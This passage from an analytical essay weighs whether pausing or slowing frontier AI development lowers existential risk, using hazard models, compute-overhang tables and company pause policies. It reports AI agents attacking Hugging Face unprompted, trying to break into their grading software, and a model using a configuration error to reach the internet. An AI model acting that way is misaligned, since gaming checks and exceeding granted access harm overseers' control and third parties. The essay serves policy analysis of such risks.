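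He starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value v. Humanity faces the same risk R of catastrophe in every century, and every catastrophe is extinction, after which nothing of value happens. (R is a risk per century, so it is not the yearly r above. A hazard of 2 per cent a year comes to a risk of about 86 per cent a century.) Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − R, through the first two with probability (1 − R)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

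v(1 − R) + v(1 − R)² + v(1 − R)³ + … = v(1 − R)/R.

The whole future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves all later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fR. Those who survive get the value of this century, v, and then face a future exactly like the one they faced at the start, worth v(1 − R)/R. Together these come to v/R, so the action is worth

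fR × v/R = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20 per cent adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.5v, or half a century's value. Halving a risk of 2 per cent adds only 1 point, but the future is then worth 50v, so the gain is the same. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century, because the next century is as risky as before.

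Some ways of relaxing the assumptions make things worse for the pessimist. If a measure cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, instead of a fixed fraction, it is worth a hundred times as much when R is 0.2 per cent as when R is 20 per cent. If later centuries are more valuable than this one, every reduction is worth more, but a high risk still keeps the total small. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth is a hundred times as valuable as the first. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5v at a risk of 20 per cent and 49,950v at a risk of 0.2 per cent.

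Lowering the risk in all centuries at once is equivalent to cutting r in the earlier table, and its value is f/(1 − f) × v/R. With R at 20 per cent, cutting risk by a tenth for ever is worth five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by 90 per cent for ever is worth 45 centuries. However, Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could hold risk down for millions of years.

A pause can still be worthwhile. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about ten years of all human life, which is a great deal by ordinary standards. Thorstad disputes the claim that any small reduction in risk must outweigh everything else. On the simple model, reducing the risk by a trillionth may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

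### The time of perils

The conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Thorstad traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many worlds gain the power to destroy themselves, and that those that learn to limit this power become safe.

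Let the dangerous period last N centuries, with risk R in each, and let the risk then drop to a low level L. Reaching safety is worth S = v(1 − L)/L. Thorstad shows that removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − R)^N] + fR(1 − R)^(N−1) × S.

The term before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds v. The term after it is the product of fR, which is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries, and the value of the safe future. The table gives the result, in centuries, of removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk.

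| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |

In the simple model, the same action was worth 0.1 centuries whatever the risk. If safety is only one century away, a higher present risk makes the action worth more, as people usually assume. If the dangerous period is long, a higher risk soon makes it worth less. The product R(1 − R)^(N−1) is largest when R equals 1/N, so with ten dangerous centuries ahead, the value of acting now falls as the risk rises above about 10 per cent a century, because humanity would probably perish in a later century.

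Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He uses the term "existential security" for a later state in which risk is low and lasting safeguards keep it low. This standard is demanding because a risk of 0.1 per cent a century means humanity would survive for about 100,000 years on average, far longer than any institution has lasted.

Thorstad calls the time-of-perils hypothesis "probably false". One argument for it is that people spend more on safety as they grow richer, much as rich countries clean up their air. *Summary* (Harris 2023) reports Thorstad's reply that the worst risks come from technology, not consumption, so a society willing to consume less would not necessarily become safer. In a forum post, Thorstad adds that arguments for the hypothesis are too weak unless they appeal to AI. Appealing to AI might help, since an aligned superintelligence could guard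 against engineered plagues, nuclear war and rival AIs. But a long-term pessimist expects people to lose control to superintelligent systems, and would ask why risk should fall after they arrive.

The assumption of a high constant risk can also be challenged. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that the yearly chance of extinction may be far below the 0.1 per cent that the economist Nicholas Stern used. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, which would make the risk 0.01 per cent or less. Giving equal credence to 0.1 and 0.01 per cent means averaging expected survival times of 1,000 and 10,000 years. The average, 5,500 years, corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 0.018 per cent, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. This argument doesn't help someone who is sure that the risk is high, but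 few people have grounds to be sure.

The dispute over astronomical value also matters less for a pause than it seems to. In the first table, cutting r from 2 to 0.5 per cent a year raised expected control from 25 years to 85, even though 0.5 per cent a year is far too high to count as existential security.

### State risk and step risk

A pause may lengthen the dangerous period that its supporters want to escape. Whether this does harm depends on the kind of danger. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up with the time spent in a situation, from step risk, which comes from making a transition, however long it takes. The risk of an asteroid hitting Earth is a state risk, while crossing a minefield is mostly a step risk, because running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

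The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI companies. Operating a dangerous model creates state risk, since each extra month gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, creates step risk. If F is capability, h(F) the state hazard per month at that level, and k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability gained, then without pauses or safety research the cumulative hazard over the whole climb is

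H = ∫ h(F) × (months spent per unit of F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Speed appears only in the state-risk integral. Slowing down raises that integral because the company spends longer at each level of capability. The step-risk integral stays the same because the company still takes every step.

Gan's example shows how much the mix of state and step risk can matter. It uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that full-speed progress from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. That risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard (H) of 1.386, which Gan assumes is half state risk and half step risk. If progress took twice as long and nobody learned anything from the extra time, the state half would double, raising H to 2.079 and the risk of catastrophe to 87.5 per cent.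 If all the risk were step risk, the slower progress would leave it at 75 per cent.

Slower development helps only if people use the time to make models or training safer. Here, safety work in the extra months would have to reduce both kinds of hazard by a third just to bring the risk back to 75 per cent. Gan assumes that safety knowledge lowers the hazard of every later model, which makes such a reduction possible, but nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the hazard.

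During a complete stop, no one trains stronger models, so there is no step risk until development resumes. State risk from the models already running continues, as do the risks of nuclear war and engineered disease. These continuing risks belong in the h of the earlier condition, h < r/p, while the step risk that people face after the stop belongs in p.

### When faster progress is safer

Economists have used state risk to argue against slowing technology down at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that earlier work assumed stagnation was perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, further progress can lower risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for more safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster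 growth both raises consumption and lowers risk.

The first step is to add up hazard over levels of technology instead of years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), an earlier version, gives the full reasoning. If the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, total risk is the hazard at each level times the time spent there, summed over all levels. If that total is finite, speeding up reduces it, even though the hazard may rise for a while. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and speeding up temporarily can't change that. Stopping forever at a level with any hazard also makes catastrophe certain. Going back to the technology of 1924, which might look safer, would mean living through the nuclear standoffs again.

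This reasoning assumes that advanced technology will eventually be safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason why it might be. In their model, new technology makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption to control it. Poor societies give up little. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a growing share on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this version avoids Thorstad's criticism of an earlier draft because technology itself now creates the danger.

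How quickly the hazard falls depends on γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Even with the best policy, catastrophe is certain unless γ is above 1, in which case the hazard eventually falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ, set today's hazard at 0.1 per cent a year, in line with Stern, and assume that a planner chooses safety policy well. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving for ever, and leaping ten years ahead in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

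On the same assumptions, freezing all technology for ten years at a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard and lowers the chance of survival from 65 to a little over 64 per cent. So even in this model, which was built to show the dangers of slow growth, a ten-year freeze would reduce total risk if it improved humanity's chance of surviving the AI transition by as little as 2 percentage points.

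The mechanism is also slow. With their parameters and growth of 2 per cent a year, the hazard eventually falls by about 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. If the hazard from AI started at 2 per cent a year and fell at that rate, the chance of permanent survival would be less than 1 per cent. If AI raised growth to 20 per cent a year and everything else in the model still held, the hazard would fall ten times as fast and the chance of permanent survival would be about 61 per cent. This is their model's best case for speed. But it requires governments to keep turning wealth into protection for people, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to stop when states no longer depend on their citizens.

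### What the case for speed requires

Step risk, the danger that comes from making new technologies, weakens the case for speed. If each technology adds the same risk however quickly the next follows, total risk doesn't depend on speed. If running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, speeding up raises total risk. Safety policy can offset that increase, particularly where one precaution covers many experiments, as when monitoring waste water catches an outbreak from any laboratory. Safety policy helps less where each laboratory needs its own equipment.

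Slowing down can lower step risk but raise total state risk, so the safest speed may be neither zero nor the fastest possible. Suppose that a stretch of progress at today's speed carries a cumulative hazard of 0.01 from state risk and 0.09 from step risk, and that the step hazard per month rises with the square of speed. Slowing to a third of today's speed cuts the total from 0.10 to 0.06. Slowing to a tenth raises it to 0.109, because exposure to state risk lasts ten times as long. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a condition in the latest version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog. The safest growth rate may be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". This is an argument against stopping for ever, not against pausing in general, as 2PM takes it to be, since even a very slow average rate can include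 a pause of several years.

The balance between technologies matters as much as speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result concerns an acceleration of everything that affects the hazard, vaccines along with pathogens. It fails in an example they give where safety tools improve steadily over time and only the dangerous technology speeds up. Humanity may survive for ever if that technology grows slowly, but catastrophe is certain if it grows quickly. AI could easily be like this. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft by Aschenbrenner, cites Wei Dai's argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, and Yudkowsky's view that unsafe AI gains more from additional computing power. If they are right, slowing AI while other research continues lets safety catch up. But AI speeds up much of that other research, so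 slowing it also holds back some protective technologies.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments balance consumption against safety sensibly, and they accept that a severe and lasting failure to do so could reverse their conclusion. They also cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments currently fall far short of this. In their own model, growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, and they do not oppose regulating risky technologies.

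Finally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure the chance that catastrophe never happens, which is of little use to someone who thinks it eventually will. On that view, speed can change only the date of the catastrophe, not its probability. They show that when γ is below 1, faster growth can shorten humanity's life expectancy, because a society stuck at a low and fairly safe level of technology might last a very long time before a catastrophe. A long-term pessimist who counts expected years, as E does, may therefore prefer delay even while accepting most of their model.

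### If a fall is certain

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a stranger argument, that safety work may make the final disaster worse. They compare it to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she fell from four feet up, where she asks for the chalk, she would break a few bones. With a better grip she climbs higher, and the fall kills her. They think safety research may similarly help developers build more powerful AI without preventing the disaster.

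Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. In the case of AI, they count an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things go worse.

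It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of response. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net under a climber would. Holists object to focusing on the first failure, because people might learn from it, or AI might do enough good beforehand to make up for it. A larger catastrophe might also happen later whether or not people prevent a smaller one first, in which case there is no reason to allow the smaller one. For example, if a terrorist is certain to destroy a town and a city, it would be absurd to let him destroy a village first merely to make the first attack smaller.

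They give the optimists and the mitigators much the same answer. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, so its reliability is limited. Danger tends to grow faster than safety, because near-perfect safety requires precise control and damage requires only power. And if the two stay roughly level, danger will sooner or later exceed safety by chance, at a time when failure does more harm. These are reasons to think the hazard won't fall quickly but, like Yampolskiy's argument about perpetual control, they don't show that it can't fall fast enough.

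One reply to the holists is that if safety measures are a bad idea on one climb, they are a bad idea on every later climb too. But this assumes that a small fall changes the future. If developers carry on after a small AI disaster, AI becomes powerful anyway, and the world suffers both the small disaster and the large one. Withholding safety measures helps only if the small disaster makes people permanently stop developing AI or teaches them how to prevent the large one.

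Suppose that a small failure costs 1 unit and a large one 100. Let s be the chance that the small failure prevents the large one, and q the chance that safety work prevents both. Without safety work the expected loss is 1 + 100(1 − s). With safety work it is 100(1 − q). Safety work is therefore better whenever

q > s − 0.01.

If a small disaster were certain to end dangerous development, s would be 1, and safety work would need a better than 99 per cent chance of success. If a small disaster has only a 5 per cent chance of doing so, safety work needs just over 4 per cent. The argument can therefore hold even if safety work has some chance of success, but only if small disasters are more likely to save humanity than safety research is. Cappelen and colleagues reply briefly to the small-chance objection that aiming for perfect safety is like throwing at a shrinking bullseye surrounded by ever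 worse hazards. That may be a good reason for a low estimate of q, the chance that safety work succeeds, but not for a higher estimate of s.

Delay isn't always bad, even when failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues concede that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall would be fatal. Beyond that point, a later failure does no more damage than an earlier one, and people gain the years in between. In the formula, E still equals d when p is zero.

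The argument is also a stronger objection to some measures than to others. Safety work that reassures investors and lets companies build stronger systems sooner can raise the power at which AI first fails. A pause doesn't do this while it lasts. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that taking their argument seriously could lead to bans on certain AI research or restrictions on hardware.

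## How much time a company pause or national slowdown buys

The d in the formula for expected years of human control is the effective delay, which can be much shorter than the length that a company or government announces for a measure. Suppose a company stops training new models for 60 days, while its other research carries on and keeps progress at 70 per cent of the usual speed. It loses 18 days. If it later makes up a third of them with chips that arrived in the meantime, the effective delay is 12 days. More generally, if a measure lasts L days, progress continues at a fraction u of its usual speed, and the company later recovers a fraction c of the lost time, then

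effective delay = L × (1 − u) × (1 − c).

This is the delay for one company. The delay for the world depends on when the first developer anywhere reaches the capability, so it could be even shorter if rivals carry on.

### Amodei's two essays

When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach anyone how dangerous ones would behave. In his September 2026 essay, he compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments persuaded him that slowing down had become worthwhile. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. The agents also tried to break into the software that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take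 over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Under the pacing he proposes, companies would continue training but take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would check that they had. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments, and those governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. He thinks alignment research could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

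In November, Amodei outlined a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a model with significantly greater capabilities before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. As The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model, though no incident prompted this. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company's safety work isn't satisfactory by January.

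According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei regards a six-week delay as "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His reason concerns Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, which the delay could weaken considerably without making powerful AI arrive much later.

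### What the waiting periods would delay

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate effective delays. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout, would delay these milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

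A waiting period postpones the later milestone by more because its effects compound. Researchers always work with a somewhat weaker model than the best one available, so the next model comes later, and the one after that later still. A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. If AI multiplies the speed of research by m between the start of the rule and the milestone, a short wait W postpones the milestone by about

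W × ln m.

A threefold speed-up gives a delay of about 1.1 times the wait, and a sevenfold speed-up about 1.9 times. Lifland's medians roughly follow this pattern, although his group's model is far more detailed.

The pretraining delay achieves so little because research continues. Anthropic's researchers still use its existing models. They can also run other experiments on the idle chips and build what they learn into the new model when they train it. In the formula above, u is close to 1. The modelled delay is only about 6 per cent of the six weeks. The pretraining delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies again to each new model.

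All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and they come from a model whose forecasts are very uncertain. For the time between AI that automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, the group's published median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A rule's effect on the date may be easier to estimate than the date itself, because the same errors affect the forecasts with and without the rule. Even so, the gap between two days and three is too small to mean much.

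The estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A law that covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities" might let a company make many small improvements, none large enough to trigger the rule.

Even the generous version gives a delay of only 3.5 to 5 months, about 15 to 40 per cent of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. He could answer that the agency would lengthen the wait and that his other proposals would slow AI development further, but nobody has yet estimated the combined effect.

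### Critics who want more

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, and that nothing advances during the waits. Six 14-day waits would then gain Anthropic 84 days. This overstates the gain, because older models and human researchers would keep working. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

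METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. Halving the pace would therefore only return Anthropic to roughly its speed in late 2025.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic recommends the longer wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt it alone. He thinks people on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever their competitors do. This argument is persuasive if Anthropic's waiting would delay the outcome, which depends on how quickly its rivals would take its place.

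Amodei's strategy is to lead the field so that others copy Anthropic's safety practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz argues that this influence doesn't justify the speedup if the practices are not good enough, and he calls even the best practice that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". He also asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to such a pause, but he might still oppose it because he believes that AI has great benefits and can be built safely.

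Lifland welcomes the November essay as a step in the right direction but thinks getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

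### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon let models run code again in a more secure way. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results.

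Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run but continued smaller training runs and tests. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, while the company still held back some smaller experimental runs.

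Both pauses have ended. The second began in September, when OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

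If all research at OpenAI had stopped during both pauses, the company would have lost 25 days of progress. It probably lost less, because smaller experiments continued in August, although the longer hold on the largest run adds some delay. The September pause was shorter but may have lost more progress per day, since researchers also couldn't use their most capable AI assistants. OpenAI's new monitoring also slows research, and it has no end date. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the models it covers, which leaves less compute for research.

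NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". An unannounced pause of unknown length gives rivals little reason to slow down too, and may tempt them to try to get ahead.

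### Chips and ideas that accumulate

Even a complete halt delays AI progress by less than the length of the halt, because companies keep installing chips during the pause and can do research faster when it ends than they could before. The computing power that builds up unused is called the compute overhang.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, provides assumptions that make it possible to work out the loss. As in his earlier example, the climb from automated software engineering to AI that beats top experts takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. If capacity is 1 at the start, it is 2^(t/12) after t months. The climb requires a fixed amount of research, equal to the capacity added up over those 18 months. After a pause of L months at the start, the same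 amount has to come from the months between L and the finish, T. This gives

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(L/12) − 1.

| Length of pause at the start | Climb after the restart | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | none |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of the climb by about five months, and a three-year pause delays it by less than two years. After the three-year pause, the climb is also five times as fast, so people have much less time to notice and correct mistakes.

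The size of the loss depends on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled only once a year and the uninterrupted climb still took 18 months, the 12-month pause would effectively delay the finish by 7.6 months. If nobody installed any new chips, the delay would be the full 12 months. A pause might discourage companies from buying chips, though they would still want many to serve customers. The loss also depends on when the pause starts. On Gan's original assumptions, a 12-month pause halfway up the scale of capability delays the finish by about 10.6 months, because so little of the climb remains that faster research can't make up much of the lost time.

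Ideas also accumulate during a pause, because researchers who can't train a large model can still look for better training methods, test them on small models and apply them when the large run begins. The table leaves this out because it assumes that capability research stops completely. Large training runs are much easier to find and count than small experiments, so a real pause would probably stop the large runs more thoroughly. If only large runs were banned, most research could continue as before, as it did during Anthropic's pretraining delay.

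### How quickly a rival catches up

Rivals limit how long one company or country can usefully wait. A rival three months behind would need three months to catch up only if it made all its progress itself. Rivals also copy the leader by reading published research, hiring people, studying its products and sometimes stealing secrets. This helps less as they run out of things to copy, so catching up may take longer.

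In Gan's simplest version, the follower advances at a speed a through its own research and closes a share δ of the gap G each month by copying, so its total speed is a + δG. Suppose the leader now halts with a gap of G₀. The follower's own research goes on at the same speed, but copying slows down as the gap shrinks, and the time it needs to catch up is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a).

Suppose a follower has been keeping pace six months behind a leader when the leader halts. If the follower then needs 12 months to catch up, copying must have supplied about 80 per cent of its progress before the halt. The follower closes about 41 per cent of the gap in the first three of those months and only 12 per cent in the last three.

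Gan takes both the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, then calculates how much the follower would have to copy for the two to be consistent. Nobody has measured the share of copying directly. A follower that had kept pace without copying would need only six months to catch up, and one with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4. So a country can halt for longer before being caught if its rival relies on copying than if the rival has a strong research programme of its own.

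According to the table, a leader that uses its entire 12-month lead to halt at the start of the climb delays the finish by only 5.2 months. A country that wanted the extra year or two that Amodei mentions would have to get the rest of the time some other way.

Slowing the follower buys the leader more time. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Better security at AI companies would slow copying, while restrictions on chip exports would act more on research capacity. Amodei favours keeping export controls even while seeking coordination with China. Mowshowitz thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei believes and that the risk of China pulling ahead during a pause is manageable. But a few added months or a somewhat larger lead would still fall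 far short of the many years Lifland considers necessary, so he thinks a unilateral slowdown can't bring the risk very low.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, since copying alone can't carry the follower past it. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed leader uses half of its compute for capability research, but about 0.85 per cent would be enough to stay ahead until the end of the climb, which would then take 47 months instead of 18. By then the lead would have shrunk to almost nothing, so the leader would have no time to respond if the follower suddenly sped up.

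### When slowing down at home raises the danger

Some people object that a slowdown by the more careful side does harm. Amodei makes this argument against a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Alexander had a similar worry about unilateral stops. Gan describes a more specific way a domestic rule could backfire, even if the leader keeps its lead.

He compares several rules in a scenario where the follower races at full speed and does less safety research than the leader. A risk ceiling slows development whenever the monthly hazard would exceed a limit. A model lag requires researchers to use a model that is some months old, which is essentially Amodei's waiting period. Without a follower, the ceiling would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65 per cent, and the lag would lower it to 68 per cent. The table gives the global chance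 when the follower's systems are included.

| Leader's policy | Global catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Global catastrophe if both countries complete the climb |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |

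The two rules that backfire, a risk ceiling and a short waiting period, slow the leader late in the climb. At full speed, the first half of the climb takes about 15 months and the second half only 3, but three quarters of the leader's hazard falls in the second half. A risk ceiling takes effect mainly then, when the hazard is high. A short waiting period adds roughly the same time to each half, which lengthens the second half far more in proportion. By contrast, a steady cut in research compute adds at least five-sixths of its delay to the first half. When the leader spends longer near the top, the follower can end up running systems nearly as powerful with weaker safeguards. Under the risk ceiling, the follower's contribution to the global chance of catastrophe rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

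This is a serious objection to a long waiting period that only one country adopts, but it depends on a strong assumption. In the middle column, the first country to complete the climb removes the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI defensively, so any delay to the first country leaves the world exposed for longer. If the danger from the follower continues until it completes its own climb, as in the last column, the lag is slightly safer than racing and the ceiling makes no visible difference. Gan also starts from an illustrative 75 per cent risk and tests particular settings of each rule, so the results don't show that Anthropic's 14 days are dangerous.

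### Limiting research compute or blocking models

Besides the waiting period, Amodei wants the law to prevent companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This restricts development where it seems dangerous, and a company would have to wait only until it had done the safety work. He accepts that officials could abuse this power and wants a defined procedure to rule out arbitrary or secret decisions.

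OpenAI also favours thresholds. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI wants companies to agree on them, while Amodei would put them in law. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them on its private code.

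Lifland and his colleagues prefer to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he thinks disputes over individual decisions are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. Similarly, Mowshowitz doesn't know how to specify the reports companies would have to file so that a determined company couldn't game them. Under thresholds, the delay could be nothing if assessors are easily satisfied, or several years if they aren't. Amodei considers this flexibility desirable because he thinks the delay should depend on how safe the models are, but anyone who believes assessors can't yet judge that would consider it a weakness.

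A cap gives a more predictable delay, but it has to be strict. On Gan's assumptions, halving a leader's research compute postpones the end of the climb by only about 4 months, because speed falls much less than compute. Cutting it by nine-tenths, to 5 per cent of all compute, postpones the end by about 15 months, nearly three times as much as the longest halt the leader could sustain. The delay also comes mostly in the earlier, less dangerous part of the climb. That is why the 5 per cent policy does much better than the ceiling and the lag in the table, although much of its advantage comes from the larger share for safety research.

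A cap slows harmless research along with dangerous research, and better algorithms gradually weaken it by getting more out of the same chips. Inspectors would also have to tell research from other work, since the same chips can run experiments or serve customers. For these reasons a government might also want thresholds, to stop a model that turned out to be dangerous despite the cap. Neither the cap nor the thresholds would restrain a foreign follower. Even with the 5 per cent policy, about three quarters of the remaining global risk in Gan's scenario comes from the follower's systems.

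## What the extra time is used for, and when to pause

Apart from the added time itself, a delay is valuable mainly for what people learn or build during it. Every estimate of what a pause would achieve depends on how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard of later AI systems. Nobody has measured this quantity, called *safety productivity*.

### How a year could cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent

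In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works through an example whose inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The project puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 per cent if the 18-month climb goes ahead at full speed, and at about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's systems and the government caps it. Gan treats this rule as equivalent to a one-year pause at the start of the climb, then calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the risk that much. The required rate is 0.0861 a month, which means that a month of research at the usual scale removes 8.3 per cent of the hazard of every later system.

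Twelve months of research at that rate multiplies later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.0861), or 0.356, so the cumulative hazard of the climb falls from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting also adds a little risk, because the AI that companies already run is slightly dangerous. Its hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as researchers learn, adding 0.018 over the year. The total hazard is 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40 per cent.

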